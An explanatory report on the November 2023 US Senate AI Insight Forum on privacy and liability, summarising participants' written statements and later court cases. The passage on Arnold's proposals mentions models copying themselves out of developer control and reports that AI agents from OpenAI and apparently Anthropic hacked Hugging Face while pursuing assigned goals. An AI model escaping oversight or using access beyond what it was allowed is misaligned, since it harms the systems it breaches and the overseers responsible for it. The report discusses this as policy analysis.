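# Who spoke at the US Senate AI Insight Forum on privacy and liability, and what they proposed

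## The meeting, its participants and the surviving record

The AI Insight Forums were nine private meetings on artificial intelligence that four US senators held between September and December 2023. Chuck Schumer of New York, a Democrat and then Senate Majority Leader, ran them with Democrat Martin Heinrich of New Mexico and Republicans Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana. The sixth forum, on 8 November 2023, covered privacy and who is legally liable when an AI system causes harm. The Senate's list names sixteen participants from law, industry, advocacy, labor and research. Most of what outsiders can learn about their views comes from the written statements they prepared for the forum.

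Schumer announced the series in June 2023 and promised that it would lead to legislation. Lawmakers would listen to experts "so we can translate these ideas into legislative action," he said in remarks quoted by Nextgov in *Schumer says 'don't count Congress out' when it comes to regulating AI* (2023). The week before the first forum, he spoke of gathering business, civil rights, defense, research, labor and the arts in one room (*Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Senate’s First AI Insight Forum*). He did not think ordinary committee hearings were enough, according to Miller's *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (2023) on the news site Tech Policy Press. The four senators, who called themselves the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, later gave a reason in their May 2024 policy roadmap, which said that AI does not fit neatly within the jurisdiction of any one committee. The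 roadmap drew on all nine forums and their more than 150 participants.

The forums were open to other senators and their staff but closed to the press and the public, whereas a committee hearing is normally public and leaves a transcript. The nearest thing to a stated reason is the Working Group's wish for an "unvarnished discussion" among people who seldom met, with senators as moderators and experts free to challenge one another.

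The session began at 2:30 p.m., according to Public Knowledge, an advocacy group whose president took part. It was held in the Kennedy Caucus Room of the Russell Senate Office Building, according to the cover page of the statement by Castro (2023), in *AI*. Schumer (2023), in *Senator Schumer Opening Statement*, said that he and Young would lead the first hour, on privacy, and Heinrich and Rounds the second, on liability. He described the challenge as getting the most from AI while protecting a fundamental right to privacy, given that many systems learn from names, addresses, and financial and medical records. He closely linked liability to privacy, saying that privacy safeguards keep people's trust in AI and that the second hour would cover when and how to hold companies accountable for violating that trust.

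Schumer also warned of emotional manipulation and of AI taking the place of friends. His original plan for the series included a separate topic, "AI's role in our social world", which never got its own forum. The sixth forum seems to have covered that topic as well, which probably explains why the guests included a psychologist and the head of a dating company.

### Who took part

The table groups the sixteen by the kind of body they came from.

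| Kind of body | Participant | Post in November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| University | Ganesh Sitaraman | Professor, Vanderbilt Law School |
| Research organization | Mackenzie Arnold | Head of Strategy, Legal Priorities Project |
| Research organization | Daniel Castro | Vice President, Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), and director of its Center for Data Innovation |
| Advocacy or other nonprofit | Samir Jain | Vice President of Policy, Center for Democracy and Technology |
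| Advocacy or other nonprofit | Chris Lewis | President and CEO, Public Knowledge |
| Advocacy or other nonprofit | Mutale Nkonde | CEO, AI for the People |
| Advocacy or other nonprofit | Rashad Robinson | President, Color Of Change |
| Advocacy or other nonprofit | Tracy Pizzo Frey | President or advisor, Common Sense Media (the lists differ) |
| Advocacy or other nonprofit | Mark Surman | President and Executive Director, Mozilla Foundation |
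| Professional or trade association | Arthur Evans Jr. | CEO, American Psychological Association |
| Professional or trade association | Sean Domnick | President, American Association for Justice (one list has Linda Lipsen, its CEO) |
| Professional or trade association | Gary Shapiro | President and CEO, Consumer Technology Association |
| Company | Bernard Kim | CEO, Match Group |
| Company | Zachary Lipton | Chief Scientific Officer, Abridge |
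| Law firm | Stuart Ingis | Chairman, Venable |
| Labor union | Stuart Appelbaum | President, Retail, Wholesale and Department Store Union |

Nobody on the list came from a company that trained the largest AI models, though those companies took part in other forums in the series. The heads of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta attended the first forum, along with a co-founder of Anthropic, and Google, Microsoft and Meta sent people to the fifth, on elections, the same morning as this one. The firms with perhaps the most to lose from a liability law aimed at model makers were therefore absent from the one session devoted to liability. Business in general did have advocates there. Shapiro's association has more than 1,300 member companies, and *Statement of Stu Ingis, Chairman of Venable LLP* (Ingis, 2023) describes three decades of building coalitions and working with business on standards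 for the use of data.

Sitaraman was the only legal academic. Arnold worked on liability at a research organization, and Lipton held a university post in machine learning. Schumer called the group "balanced", which is fair as a description of the mix of industry and its critics, but one law professor is not many for an hour on liability law. Academics were scarce across the series, though. Miller counted fourteen among the 108 people who attended the first six forums, compared with 44 from industry.

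The two published lists of participants disagree in a few places, most importantly on who represented the American Association for Justice, a trial lawyers' group. The Working Group listed Sean Domnick, its president, while Miller listed Linda Lipsen, its chief executive. Either could plausibly have represented the association, since Lipsen had been chief executive since April 2010, according to the biographical note on her in *The House version of the “big, beautiful bill” would block consumer protections*. Domnick is the better-supported candidate because Schumer's Senate site hosts the association's statement under his name. But that name shows only who was due to speak, so it doesn't rule out a late substitution.

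The lists also have smaller discrepancies in job titles. The Senate list calls Sitaraman an assistant professor, but Miller lists him as holding a named chair. Universities reserve such chairs for senior professors, so the Senate title is almost certainly a mistake. The Senate list gives Pizzo Frey's title as "President" and Miller gives it as "Advisor", and neither list shows which is right. Miller's list calls Lipton the chief executive of Abridge, but Miller's text and the Senate list both call him its chief scientific officer.

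### Developers and deployers

Much of the afternoon's subject depends on the distinction between developers and deployers. A developer builds or trains an AI model, and a deployer uses an AI system in a product or service. If one company trains a language model and a bank builds it into a service for loan applicants, the first company is the developer and the bank is the deployer. One company can be both. There can also be more than two parties. In an interview with Miller, Jain described one entity creating the training data, another developing the model and a third writing the application on top. If the loan service treats an applicant unlawfully, any of these parties may be at fault, and the applicant can rarely tell which. The Working Group reported that participants saw this layering, the opacity of some algorithms and a lack of legal clarity as reasons why liability might be hard to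 assign.

### Six of the written statements

In *Written Statement of Gary Shapiro, President and CEO, Consumer Technology Association*, Shapiro (2023) made the broadest case for industry. He asked for a single federal privacy law that would displace state laws (preemption). He thought courts could handle liability under existing products liability law, the mostly state-made law on harm from defective products, provided that policymakers kept it up to date. He also wanted Congress to shield AI innovators from "frivolous and unfounded lawsuits". His association's policy framework offers a safe harbor, meaning a legal protection, to companies that hold a certificate of compliance with an accepted AI standard. Companies may issue that certificate to themselves, which seems a weak basis for legal protection. Shapiro cited an estimate from ITIF, Castro's organization, that having no federal privacy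 law would cost more than $1 trillion over ten years.

Kim, whose company, Match Group, owns Tinder and Hinge, took a different position on Section 230, the 1996 federal provision that shields online services from liability for content that others supply. Match Group favored reforming it, "often as a lone voice in the tech sector". For AI, Kim supported legislation that would give companies similar protections if they built industry-standard safety and privacy into their products. The effect would depend largely on who wrote the standard. He spent most of his statement on Match Group's own principles and safety tools, including a prompt that asks users to reconsider a message before sending it. Users had revised or deleted more than 500 million messages after seeing the prompt. On one dating site, it now appeared 84% less often, which Kim took as a sign that users had learned to behave better,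 though they may also have learned to avoid the words that triggered it.

Robinson (2023), in *Statement to the United States Senate Insight Forum on Artificial Intelligence*, concentrated on racial bias in policing, lending, housing and health care. His clearest example was an algorithm that many hospitals used to decide which patients needed care. Black patients had to be much sicker than white patients to get the same recommendation. Some of his other evidence is less direct, such as a racial gap in home ownership that he doesn't show was caused by software. Robinson wanted AI systems whose workings people can understand, and enforcement with money behind it. He argued that cars became safe because of law and regulation, not the makers' benevolence. He named four bills for Congress to pass: the Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act, the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, the American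 Data Privacy and Protection Act and the Algorithmic Accountability Act.

In *AI Insight Forum*, Appelbaum wrote about the workplace. His union represents about 100,000 workers, and most of his examples concerned Amazon. He wrote that warehouse staff had to install an app that requested access to their location, camera and microphone. According to him, scanners timed their pauses to the second, an algorithm raised each worker's quota as that worker sped up, and those who missed their targets could learn from the app that they had lost their jobs. These are allegations from a union that was organizing in the same industries, and Amazon was not represented at the forum to answer them.

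Appelbaum proposed that employers should notify workers of every use of AI and all data collection, and that the law should require data minimization, under which a company may collect and use only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose. He also proposed that workers or a state agency should have a say before an employer introduces new technology. He used "accountability" to mean this advance approval, and he proposed no rule about damages.

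Evans (2023) did not either, in *Written Testimony of Arthur C. Evans Jr., PhD*. He argued that psychologists should help to design, test and regulate AI, and that companies should not simply give young people tools made for adults. He also said that users of mental health apps and chatbots should know what data a company collects, who can see it and what happens to it after they stop using the product. Evans cited a survey in which 51% of workers who worried about AI said that their work harmed their mental health, compared with 29% of those who did not. The survey does not show whether worrying about AI caused the harm, because people in stressful jobs may worry more about everything, including AI.

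The Senate site also hosts a statement by Pizzo Frey, whose organization, Common Sense Media, campaigns on children's use of media and technology. Miller lists children's online safety among the issues the forum discussed, but the list does not show who spoke about each issue.

### What the record can prove

No public transcript of the sixth forum has been found. *Senator Schumer Closing Statement* (Schumer, 2023) summarizes that morning's elections forum, but no equivalent has been found for the afternoon. The surviving record consists of the written statements, Schumer's opening remarks, one paragraph in the roadmap, and what participants and senators told reporters afterwards.

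The written statements are good evidence of what each person or organization wanted from Congress, but not of what anyone said aloud. Sixteen speakers in two hours would have averaged seven and a half minutes each even if no senator spoke, and Evans's statement alone runs to more than five pages. No committee was taking testimony, although Public Knowledge wrote that Lewis "testified" and Castro's cover page has the word "hearing". There is separate evidence that some participants attended. The Legal Priorities Project reported in its summary of Arnold (2023), in *AI Insight Forum*, that Arnold spoke, and Lewis, Jain and Surman discussed the session with Miller.

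Accounts of the discussion differ slightly on how widely participants agreed about national privacy rules. The Washington Examiner's *Schumer artificial intelligence forums address elections and privacy* reports that Schumer told reporters the entire panel agreed on the need for comprehensive national rules, and adds that the panelists could not point to a single bill that would provide them. Miller found that attendees "seemed to largely agree" that AI legislation must include privacy rules. In the roadmap, the Working Group credited only "some participants" with the view that a national standard would give developers legal certainty and protect consumers. These accounts are compatible, since people can want the same law for different reasons, but nobody outside the room can check Schumer's claim that the entire panel agreed.

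Miller reported that the liability discussion was largely about Section 230, which the Working Group's paragraph does not mention. Relying on Jain's recollection, Miller also reported that most participants would place liability on whoever could best prevent the harm.

Which senators attended is just as uncertain. Miller named eleven, besides the four hosts, who came to part of at least one forum on 8 November, but the list doesn't separate the morning from the afternoon. It includes Maria Cantwell of Washington, who then chaired the Commerce Committee, which would have had a large part in any federal privacy law. She may have come only for the session on elections.

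## Who should pay when an AI system causes harm

Jain described to Miller the principle that liability should fall on whoever can best prevent the harm, but people who accept it can still disagree about who that is. The company that trained a model knows most about the model, while the business that uses it knows most about the people it affects. According to Jain, the senators were very interested in where along this chain to apply negligence and where to apply strict liability, which applies even if no one was careless.

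In *Statement of Samir Jain*, Jain (2023) said the party who should pay could depend on what caused the harm, so he did not pick one. He saw no need for a wholly new liability regime, because civil rights law, consumer protection law and the rules on fraud and defamation still apply when AI is involved. But companies that build AI do not always resemble the businesses those laws traditionally cover, and an injured person may not know that anyone used an AI system.

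### Developers, deployers or both

Castro wanted liability to rest on deployers, whom he called operators, because they make the decisions that most affect other people. The same language model may run a customer service chatbot and a health app, and its developer can't easily foresee the risks of both. He would ask whether a deployer had been negligent or malicious, and whether it had taken reasonable steps against foreseeable risks. Careless deployers would face heavier penalties than those acting in good faith. Castro wrote mostly about regulators and penalties, so it isn't clear what a careful deployer would owe someone its system injured.

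In *Statement to the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, Arnold (2023) put more of the burden on developers. Victims may first sue the companies closest to the harm, but those companies are often small, with less power to prevent the harm and less money to pay for it. If they pay, large developers have less reason to make their models safe.

Each argument fits some failures better than others. A clinic that uses a general-purpose chatbot to set drug doses has made a bad choice of its own. But if a model produces made-up drug interactions in every product built on it, only the developer can fix the problem at its source. Castro is right that developers can't foresee every use, but they may still foresee some.

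Lewis said that developers and deployers should pay, since in some cases only they can see the model, the training data or audit results. Which of the two should pay would depend on the facts, and he wanted Congress to give judges guidelines for deciding. He would hold end users responsible for using AI maliciously or negligently, but not for structural harms, which come from how the system itself works. Lewis said Public Knowledge had no complete liability proposal. He wanted an expert digital regulator, which could also write safe harbors from liability where they made sense.

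Domnick's group, the American Association for Justice, wanted people to be able to sue developers and deployers directly. It said businesses should be liable for decisions they hand to an AI system, and companies should be liable for training a system badly. The association argued that large technology companies treat regulators' fines as a cost of doing business and change only when they face lawsuits. It represents trial lawyers, who have an obvious interest in that conclusion. The association also asked Congress to define which harms people can sue over, including data breaches and discrimination, because companies have argued that a loss of privacy is not a legal injury.

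One of the association's examples was a lawsuit against Workday, whose software helps employers screen job applicants. The case has since become a test of whether a supplier can be liable for its customers' decisions. The plaintiffs say that the software discriminates by race, sex, age and disability, which Workday denies. The federal court in San Francisco rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency. It accepted that Workday could be its customers' "agent", because they had plausibly delegated rejecting and advancing candidates to it, according to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026). This supports Jain's and Lewis's view that existing law can apply to AI companies, at least enough for a case to proceed.

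In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin provisionally let applicants aged 40 or over pursue the age claim together, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). In June 2026 she ruled that Workday must also face claims under California law, even for applicants and jobs outside the state, because it allegedly acted from its California headquarters. She also allowed a claim that the software uses signs such as gaps in employment to screen out people with disabilities to proceed, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026).

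More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to break up that group and refuse the wider class actions the plaintiffs want. It called itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge" and said each customer switches on and configures the features, as Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reported. That is very close to Castro's argument. A hearing on the class actions is due in March 2027, according to Dayton's BIN 1340's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). None of these rulings decides whether the software discriminated.

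### Arnold's case for strict liability and duties to test

Arnold proposed the most detailed liability plan among the statements described here, with twelve recommendations grouped under four problems. The first problem is deliberate misuse. Liability does little to deter people who already know they are breaking the law, and they may have no money to compensate their victims. The developer may also avoid liability, because a court can treat the criminal's act as an intervening cause that breaks the legal link between the developer and the harm.

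Arnold therefore asked Congress to make developers and some deployers strictly liable for attacks on critical infrastructure and for harm from biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. Arnold reasoned that whoever creates such a grave danger should bear its cost by default, as the law already requires of companies that release hazardous chemicals. The comparison is imperfect because a company that spills a chemical does the damage itself, whereas an AI developer would be paying for what someone else did with its model. The case for making the developer pay depends on how much it could have done to prevent the misuse.

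The second recommendation concerned model weights, the learned numbers that make a model work. Anyone who has the weights can remove the model's safeguards, and the developer cannot get the weights back. Arnold pointed out that Meta's LLaMA model had leaked a week after Meta announced it. Congress could make developers strictly liable for malicious use of stolen models and openly released weights, or it could require them to keep weights secure.

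Arnold warned that if developers were liable only when their model weights were stolen, they could avoid liability by publishing the weights. Arnold also valued open release as a source of innovation, and suggested applying strict liability only to the largest developers or letting companies apply for a safe harbor. At a minimum, leading developers would have to maintain adequate security under rules that an agency kept up to date.

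A third recommendation would require developers to test for capabilities that criminals could misuse, and to build safeguards that users cannot easily remove. Read strictly, this might prevent developers from openly releasing any model with dangerous capabilities, because access to the weights lets users remove the safeguards. However, Surman told Miller that he had expected people at the forum to present open models as a security risk and was surprised by how little division there was.

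The second problem Arnold listed is that AI models can turn out to have abilities nobody predicted, so a court may decide that the resulting harm was unforeseeable and that nobody is liable. Arnold first proposed varying when legal duties apply. Developers should have to look in advance for risks of harm that would be hard to undo, such as the disruption of a financial system. Where people can contain and repair the damage, the law should reward finding and fixing it quickly. Arnold also recommended duties to test for emerging capabilities and, after release, to monitor models, report harm and repair or withdraw any model that remained dangerous. Some companies already do this voluntarily, and Arnold thought that unclear law put them at a competitive disadvantage.

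The last recommendation under this heading was strict liability when a model causes harm by acting without human oversight, for example by copying itself out of its developer's control, altering itself or pursuing its own goals. Arnold called "the model did it" an untenable defense and wanted the law to assign responsibility to a person or company in every such case.

Arnold wrote in 2023 that existing systems had not shown such autonomy, but that has changed. In August 2026 Techdirt reported that OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a repository of AI models, and that Anthropic had admitted to something similar. Techdirt's Mike Masnick argued that these agents had not gone rogue, because they were pursuing the goals people had set them by any means available. If he is right, Arnold's phrase "self-directed goal-seeking" might not cover these incidents, even though it seems to describe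 them. That same month, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that under the federal hacking law a person does the "accessing", not the AI agent. The ruling is consistent with Arnold's view that a model can't take the blame, but it doesn't settle whether the developer or the user should.

The law professor John McGinnis has argued against strict liability for AI altogether. In a passage quoted in JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), he wrote that courts see the injuries and miss the less visible benefits, so strict liability could discourage systems that do far more good than harm. This is a serious objection to a general rule, but it has less force against Arnold's plan, which mostly reserves strict liability for a few kinds of extreme harm and for models that escape human control.

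### Splitting the loss between several companies

Arnold's third problem is how to divide the cost when several companies contributed to an injury. The main proposal was joint and several liability, which lets the victim collect the whole loss from any one responsible party. The victim usually can't tell which company caused what, and Arnold thought the companies could bargain among themselves over how much each should pay.

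In a hypothetical case, a clinic uses a diagnostic app built on another company's AI model. The app misses an illness, and the patient loses $1,000,000. A court finds the model's developer 60% at fault, the app company 30% and the clinic 10%, but the app company is insolvent. If each company pays only its own share, the patient collects $600,000 from the developer and $100,000 from the clinic, which leaves $300,000 unpaid. Under joint and several liability, the patient collects the full sum, and the solvent companies have to cover the missing $300,000. The table uses an assumed split of six to one, in proportion to their fault.

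| Rule | Developer pays | App company pays | Clinic pays | Patient collects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each pays its own share | $600,000 | $0 | $100,000 | $700,000 |
| Joint and several liability | $857,143 | $0 | $142,857 | $1,000,000 |
| Deployers only, each paying its own share | $0 | $0 | $100,000 | $100,000 |

The last row shows one reading of Castro's rule, in which the developer owes nothing and the app company and the clinic, both counted as deployers here, owe only their own shares. Castro did not say how deployers should divide a loss. If a court ignored the developer's share and split the whole loss between the two deployers, with the app company owing three times as much as the clinic, the clinic would owe $250,000. If the two deployers were jointly liable for the whole loss, the clinic would owe the full $1,000,000 for a failure that was mostly the developer's. Castro's rule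 could therefore leave either the patient or the clinic with most of the loss, and the developer with none.

Arnold worried about small companies being first in court, but did not mention that joint and several liability could make this more expensive for them. The patient may well sue the clinic alone, because it is nearby and familiar. The clinic would then have to pay the full sum and try to recover $857,143 from a much richer developer.

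The next recommendation, which addresses part of that difficulty, concerns indemnification, a contractual promise to cover another company's legal losses. In the example, the developer could refuse to supply its model unless the clinic agreed to indemnify it, leaving the clinic to bear the entire $1,000,000. Arnold expected a few developers of highly desirable models to be able to demand such terms, and wanted Congress to limit them. Developers could still choose to indemnify their users. In the Legal Priorities Project's milder summary of the statement, the recommendation is only that Congress "consider some limitations".

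### Whether an AI system is a product

The third recommendation on dividing costs was that Congress should declare AI systems to be products. Products liability can reach every company in the supply chain. Arnold also liked that it makes courts compare risks with benefits and ask how much safety was technically feasible, which partly answers McGinnis's objection. Arnold acknowledged that it is weaker on defects that appear only after release or after someone has altered the model. Products liability is also mainly state law, so a federal declaration might only encourage the states to settle the question.

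Courts have traditionally hesitated to treat software as a product, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. But in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product claims go ahead in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. A mother had sued Google and the maker of Character.AI, an app for talking to chatbot characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She said he had become addicted to the app. The judge held that the app is a product where the alleged defect lies in its design, but not where it lies in ideas or expression within the app, as Winston & Strawn explained. This distinction is hard to apply to a chatbot because its harmful words are both expression and a result of its design.

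No higher court is likely to review the decision. In January 2026 the companies agreed in principle to settle this and related lawsuits on undisclosed terms, with no admission of liability in the court filings, according to Fortune (2026). The judge then dismissed the case (Mealey's, *Family Settles AI Chatbot Negligence Suit Against Character Technologies*, 2026). The decision is one trial judge's early ruling, which other courts may find persuasive but don't have to follow.

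The question is unsettled for social media too. According to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*, California courts are still deciding whether platform features are products. But a jury there found Meta and YouTube negligent in March 2026 for designing addictive features, so victims can evidently win some of these cases without a ruling that the features are products.

The European Union has given a clearer answer. When Arnold wrote, the EU had only proposed to treat AI systems as products. In October 2024 it adopted a revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software, including AI systems, and does not require victims to prove negligence. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. It applies only to products that reach the market after that date, so its effect on AI cases is still unknown.

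The American Association for Justice had reservations about product claims, even though its members are lawyers who bring them. It said technology companies wanted every driverless car crash to be treated as a product case instead of under decades of ordinary car accident law, and it objected because product cases are much harder for victims to win. Arnold's proposal would help victims most if it added product claims to negligence claims rather than replacing them.

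### Section 230 and generative AI

The fourth problem Arnold raised was that federal law might block lawsuits that state law allows. Arnold proposed a savings clause to keep state remedies in force, and wanted Congress to make clear that Section 230 does not cover generative AI. Arnold reasoned that a generative model creates new content, whereas Section 230 protects those who host existing content. Lewis read the current law the same way. The American Association for Justice wanted Congress to rule out immunity for AI and supported a Senate bill to do so.

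Castro largely accepted that Section 230 might not protect AI-generated answers, as many legal observers thought, so he wanted Congress to change the law. Section 230 protects a search engine that shows a defamatory snippet from someone else's website, but the same search engine could face many expensive lawsuits if it used AI to answer the question. Castro thought both services deserved the same protection because both take a user's request and build a result from outside information. His amendment would cover content that a service generates automatically using information from others.

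The analogy works best when an AI system accurately summarizes a false article, and badly when the system makes up the falsehood. A Munich court considered a made-up falsehood in 2026. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, had wrongly linked two publishers to scams by mixing them up with other companies and drawing connections that appeared in none of the linked sources. The court treated the overview as Google's own content and issued a temporary injunction, according to Techdirt. German law has no bearing on Section 230, but Castro's amendment might protect errors like these. Since language models learn from other people's text, almost anything they write could count as generated from others' information.

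No US ruling seems to have settled whether Section 230 covers generative AI, though a lower court could have issued one without attracting much attention. The closest recent case is the activist Robby Starbuck's suit against Google, whose Bard chatbot allegedly spread false accusations of sexual assault against him. On 24 July 2026 a Delaware judge let the suit proceed and said that at this stage it depended on ordinary defamation precedents. Claims Journal's account of the ruling, *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026), does not mention Section 230.

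Castro's concern about legal costs became more pressing in August 2026, when the Ninth Circuit held, in a social media case against Meta, that a company cannot immediately appeal a trial judge's denial of Section 230 protection. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, objected that services would have to fight long and costly lawsuits before they could appeal. The same would presumably apply to an AI company sued in that circuit, even if Congress adopted Castro's amendment.

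### Forced arbitration

These rules matter less if the injured person has already agreed not to go to court. The American Association for Justice asked Congress to ban forced arbitration in AI cases, where a company's terms require customers to take any dispute to a private arbitrator. The association argued that few people read these terms, that companies choose arbitrators who favor them, and that a customer is less likely to win than to be struck by lightning. It gave no source for the lightning comparison. Its better argument was that Congress set a precedent in 2022 by giving victims of sexual harassment and assault the choice between arbitration and court.

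The association also wanted to ban class action waivers, in which customers give up the right to sue as a group. The Workday case suggests that this could matter as much as the ban on arbitration, because a rejected applicant can hardly tell from one application whether software discriminated, and few would pay for a lawsuit to find out.

Companies do not always succeed in forcing arbitration. In September 2026 a federal judge in California refused to send ChatGPT users' claims against Microsoft to arbitration, but dismissed their antitrust claim, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*. That dispute was about competition in cloud computing, so it is a poor guide to what would happen to someone injured by an AI system.

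## Privacy law, state law and regulation before harm occurs

Courts usually deal with harm after it has happened, but many participants wanted Congress to act earlier, beginning with the personal data that companies feed into AI systems. Castro, Lewis and Jain all favored a comprehensive federal privacy law, as did Ingis (2023), in *Statement of Stu Ingis*, and Surman (2023), in *Written Submission*. The United States had no such law. Congress had passed separate laws for health, finance, children's data and a few other areas, and had mostly left states free to go further, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Preemption and Privacy Law* (2025). The five wanted quite different laws, though, and the sharpest disagreement at the forum was over what should happen to existing state laws.

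### The American Data Privacy and Protection Act

Lewis based his case on the American Data Privacy and Protection Act (ADPPA), a bill that had already failed. A House committee approved it by 53 votes to 2 in July 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, H.R. 8152* (2022). The record for U.S. Congress' *American Data Privacy and Protection Act* (2022) ends that December, when the bill was placed on the House calendar. Someone would have had to introduce it again, which Lewis told Miller he hoped would happen. Surman and Robinson also supported the bill. Until Congress acted, Surman wanted the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main consumer protection regulator, to write its own privacy rules.

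The bill's central rule was data minimization. A company could collect, use or transfer personal data only as far as was reasonably necessary and proportionate to provide what the customer had asked for, unless it had one of seventeen other permitted purposes. A weather app could use a customer's location to give a forecast, but it would need one of those other purposes to build a history of where the customer had been. Lewis thought this would spare people from reading privacy policies and managing consent menus. It would also clarify which data companies could use to train AI models, and reduce the risk of data theft because companies would collect less.

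The ADPPA would also have let people see, correct and delete the data a company held about them. Lewis considered deletion especially powerful for AI, because a company that may have to delete data has less reason to hoard it. He pointed out that Europeans could already request deletion. Deleting a record from a database is much easier than removing its influence from a model trained on it. Surman asked, without claiming to have an answer, how people could object once a company had irreversibly trained a model on their data.

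Lewis thought any effective privacy law had to include civil rights protections. The ADPPA would have barred most companies from using data in ways that discriminate by race, sex and other protected characteristics. Companies holding very large amounts of data would have had to assess the potential harms of their algorithms and send the results to the FTC. An example from Jain shows why privacy and discrimination overlap, since an employer's software can discriminate by ranking people on data as ordinary as an address. Xerox found that employees who lived far from work were more likely to quit, but it decided not to screen applicants by commute because those with long commutes tended to come from poorer neighborhoods.

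Lewis also expected the law to help smaller AI companies compete with the giants, which collect vast amounts of data from their own users. This is less convincing because, by his own account, start-ups generally get their data from intermediaries, and the ADPPA would have put extra duties on companies that make most of their money from such data. The law might therefore have hurt start-ups more than the giants.

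### Consent and training data

Without naming the ADPPA, Jain asked for much of what it contained, including data minimization, limits on targeted advertising and a national registry of data brokers, the companies that trade in personal data. If Congress could not pass a general privacy law, he wanted these rules in any AI bill. He mainly wanted to move the work of protecting privacy from individuals to companies. He thought asking people for consent depends on a fiction, since hardly anyone reads privacy policies.

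Relying on consent can also skew a model if some groups refuse to share their data more often than others. Jain therefore wanted developers to have duties of their own. They should avoid sources full of identifying information, leave out biometric data such as face scans, and use software to strip out names, email addresses and Social Security numbers. They should also test whether a finished model reveals information about people in its training data. For example, if a model that recommends HIV treatments was trained on patient records, an attacker who can work out that someone's record was in the training data learns that the person probably has HIV.

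Surman agreed with Jain on most things but wrote that informed consent must remain the core of data collection. Nkonde, in *AI for the People Remarks on AI Liability*, wanted to ban the use of consumers' data without their knowledge or consent. A developer using text from the whole web probably couldn't comply with that, since it can't ask everyone whose name appears there. Jain's approach is more practical, but it offers less to people who do not want to be in the data.

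### Opt-outs and industry codes

Castro thought AI raises no fundamentally new privacy problems, though it may make some old ones worse. Employers already monitored their staff, advertisers guessed people's ages and politics, and search engines turned up Social Security numbers left online. Faked pictures are also old, and a famous portrait of Abraham Lincoln has his head on the body of another politician, John C. Calhoun. Castro expected many of the fears about AI to fade, as he thought they had with earlier technologies, and he opposed any privacy law specific to AI.

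The general law he wanted would give people basic rights, such as a right to opt out of data collection. An opt-out lets a company collect data until the customer notices and objects, whereas the ADPPA's data minimization approach would require the company to justify collecting it. Castro also proposed narrower measures: one national rule for reporting data breaches, laws against sharing faked intimate images, and accuracy standards for the facial recognition systems that government buys.

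His comparison with search engines is the weakest part of the argument. If the owner of a web page takes it down, search engines will eventually stop showing it, but a model that has memorized the page still has the information.

Lipton (2023), in *Focusing the AI Policy Conversation*, gave Castro some support from medicine. Lipton's company, Abridge, turns recordings of medical appointments into draft notes, so he had both direct experience of the problem and a commercial interest in it. His biggest privacy concerns by far were those of any health company, such as storing data securely and controlling who sees it. He accepted that a model might repeat one patient's details to another, but said such leaks had been somewhat rare and were more likely after long training on a small dataset. He said developers could measure how often this happened and train only on records with the identifying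 details removed.

Ingis preferred self-regulation to broad restrictions on data. One of the industry groups he worked with, the Alliance for Trust in AI, was developing general principles and codes of practice for specific industries. He argued that companies can revise such codes quickly as the technology changes, and that enforcement bodies can make sure members follow them. He also wanted a federal privacy law that took a "co-regulatory" approach, in which government normally sets the basic rules and industry works out the details. But he did not say who would approve the codes or what would happen to a company that broke one, which makes it difficult to tell co-regulation from self-regulation.

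Ingis made a better point about the value of data. A developer needs accurate and representative data to check whether its system treats some groups worse than others. A strict minimization rule could hinder the bias checks that Lewis wanted, unless Congress allowed for them.

### Whether federal law should override state law

Castro and Ingis wanted a federal privacy law to preempt state ones. Castro wanted simpler regulation that would do less damage to innovation, and Ingis wanted clear protections that were uniform nationwide. Shapiro (2023), in *Written Statement of Gary Shapiro*, gave the industry's reasons most fully. He argued that data crosses state borders in seconds, and that a federal minimum that let states add requirements would confuse consumers and developers. He expected small businesses to bear more than $200 billion of the $1 trillion cost that he attributed to the lack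 of a federal law.

Shapiro also predicted that without federal action all 50 states would end up with different laws. By August 2025 at least 19 states had comprehensive privacy laws, according to the Congressional Research Service, but these generally gave consumers similar rights. Complying with 19 similar laws still costs more than complying with one, though probably much less than complying with 19 very different ones.

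The American Association for Justice wanted Congress to leave state law alone, including both statutes and common law, which judges develop case by case. The association argued that state remedies, including private rights of action, are the main reason large technology companies obey the law. It praised California and Illinois for leading the way on personal and biometric data, and thought states could tailor protections to their own residents.

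The ADPPA included something for each side. It would have overridden state laws "covered by" its provisions, including the comprehensive privacy laws of California, Colorado, Connecticut, Utah and Virginia. But it would have preserved sixteen categories of state law and several named statutes, among them Illinois's biometric data law. It would also have created a federal private right of action, starting two years after enactment. California officials still lobbied hard against the bill's preemption, and Nancy Pelosi, a Californian and then Speaker of the House, sided with them, according to Brookings' *Will California be the death of national privacy legislation*.

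Endorsing the ADPPA therefore meant endorsing substantial preemption of state law. Lewis did not mention this in his statement, though Public Knowledge described the bill as setting a national standard. His position on state privacy law was closer to Castro's than to that of the trial lawyers, who agreed with him about Section 230.

Arnold was worried about a different part of state law, tort law, which lets people sue for compensation after they are injured. Privacy statutes instead set rules in advance for what companies may do with data. Congress could override one and keep the other. For instance, a national privacy law might replace California's rules on collecting data, while a Californian injured by a badly designed chatbot could still sue under state law.

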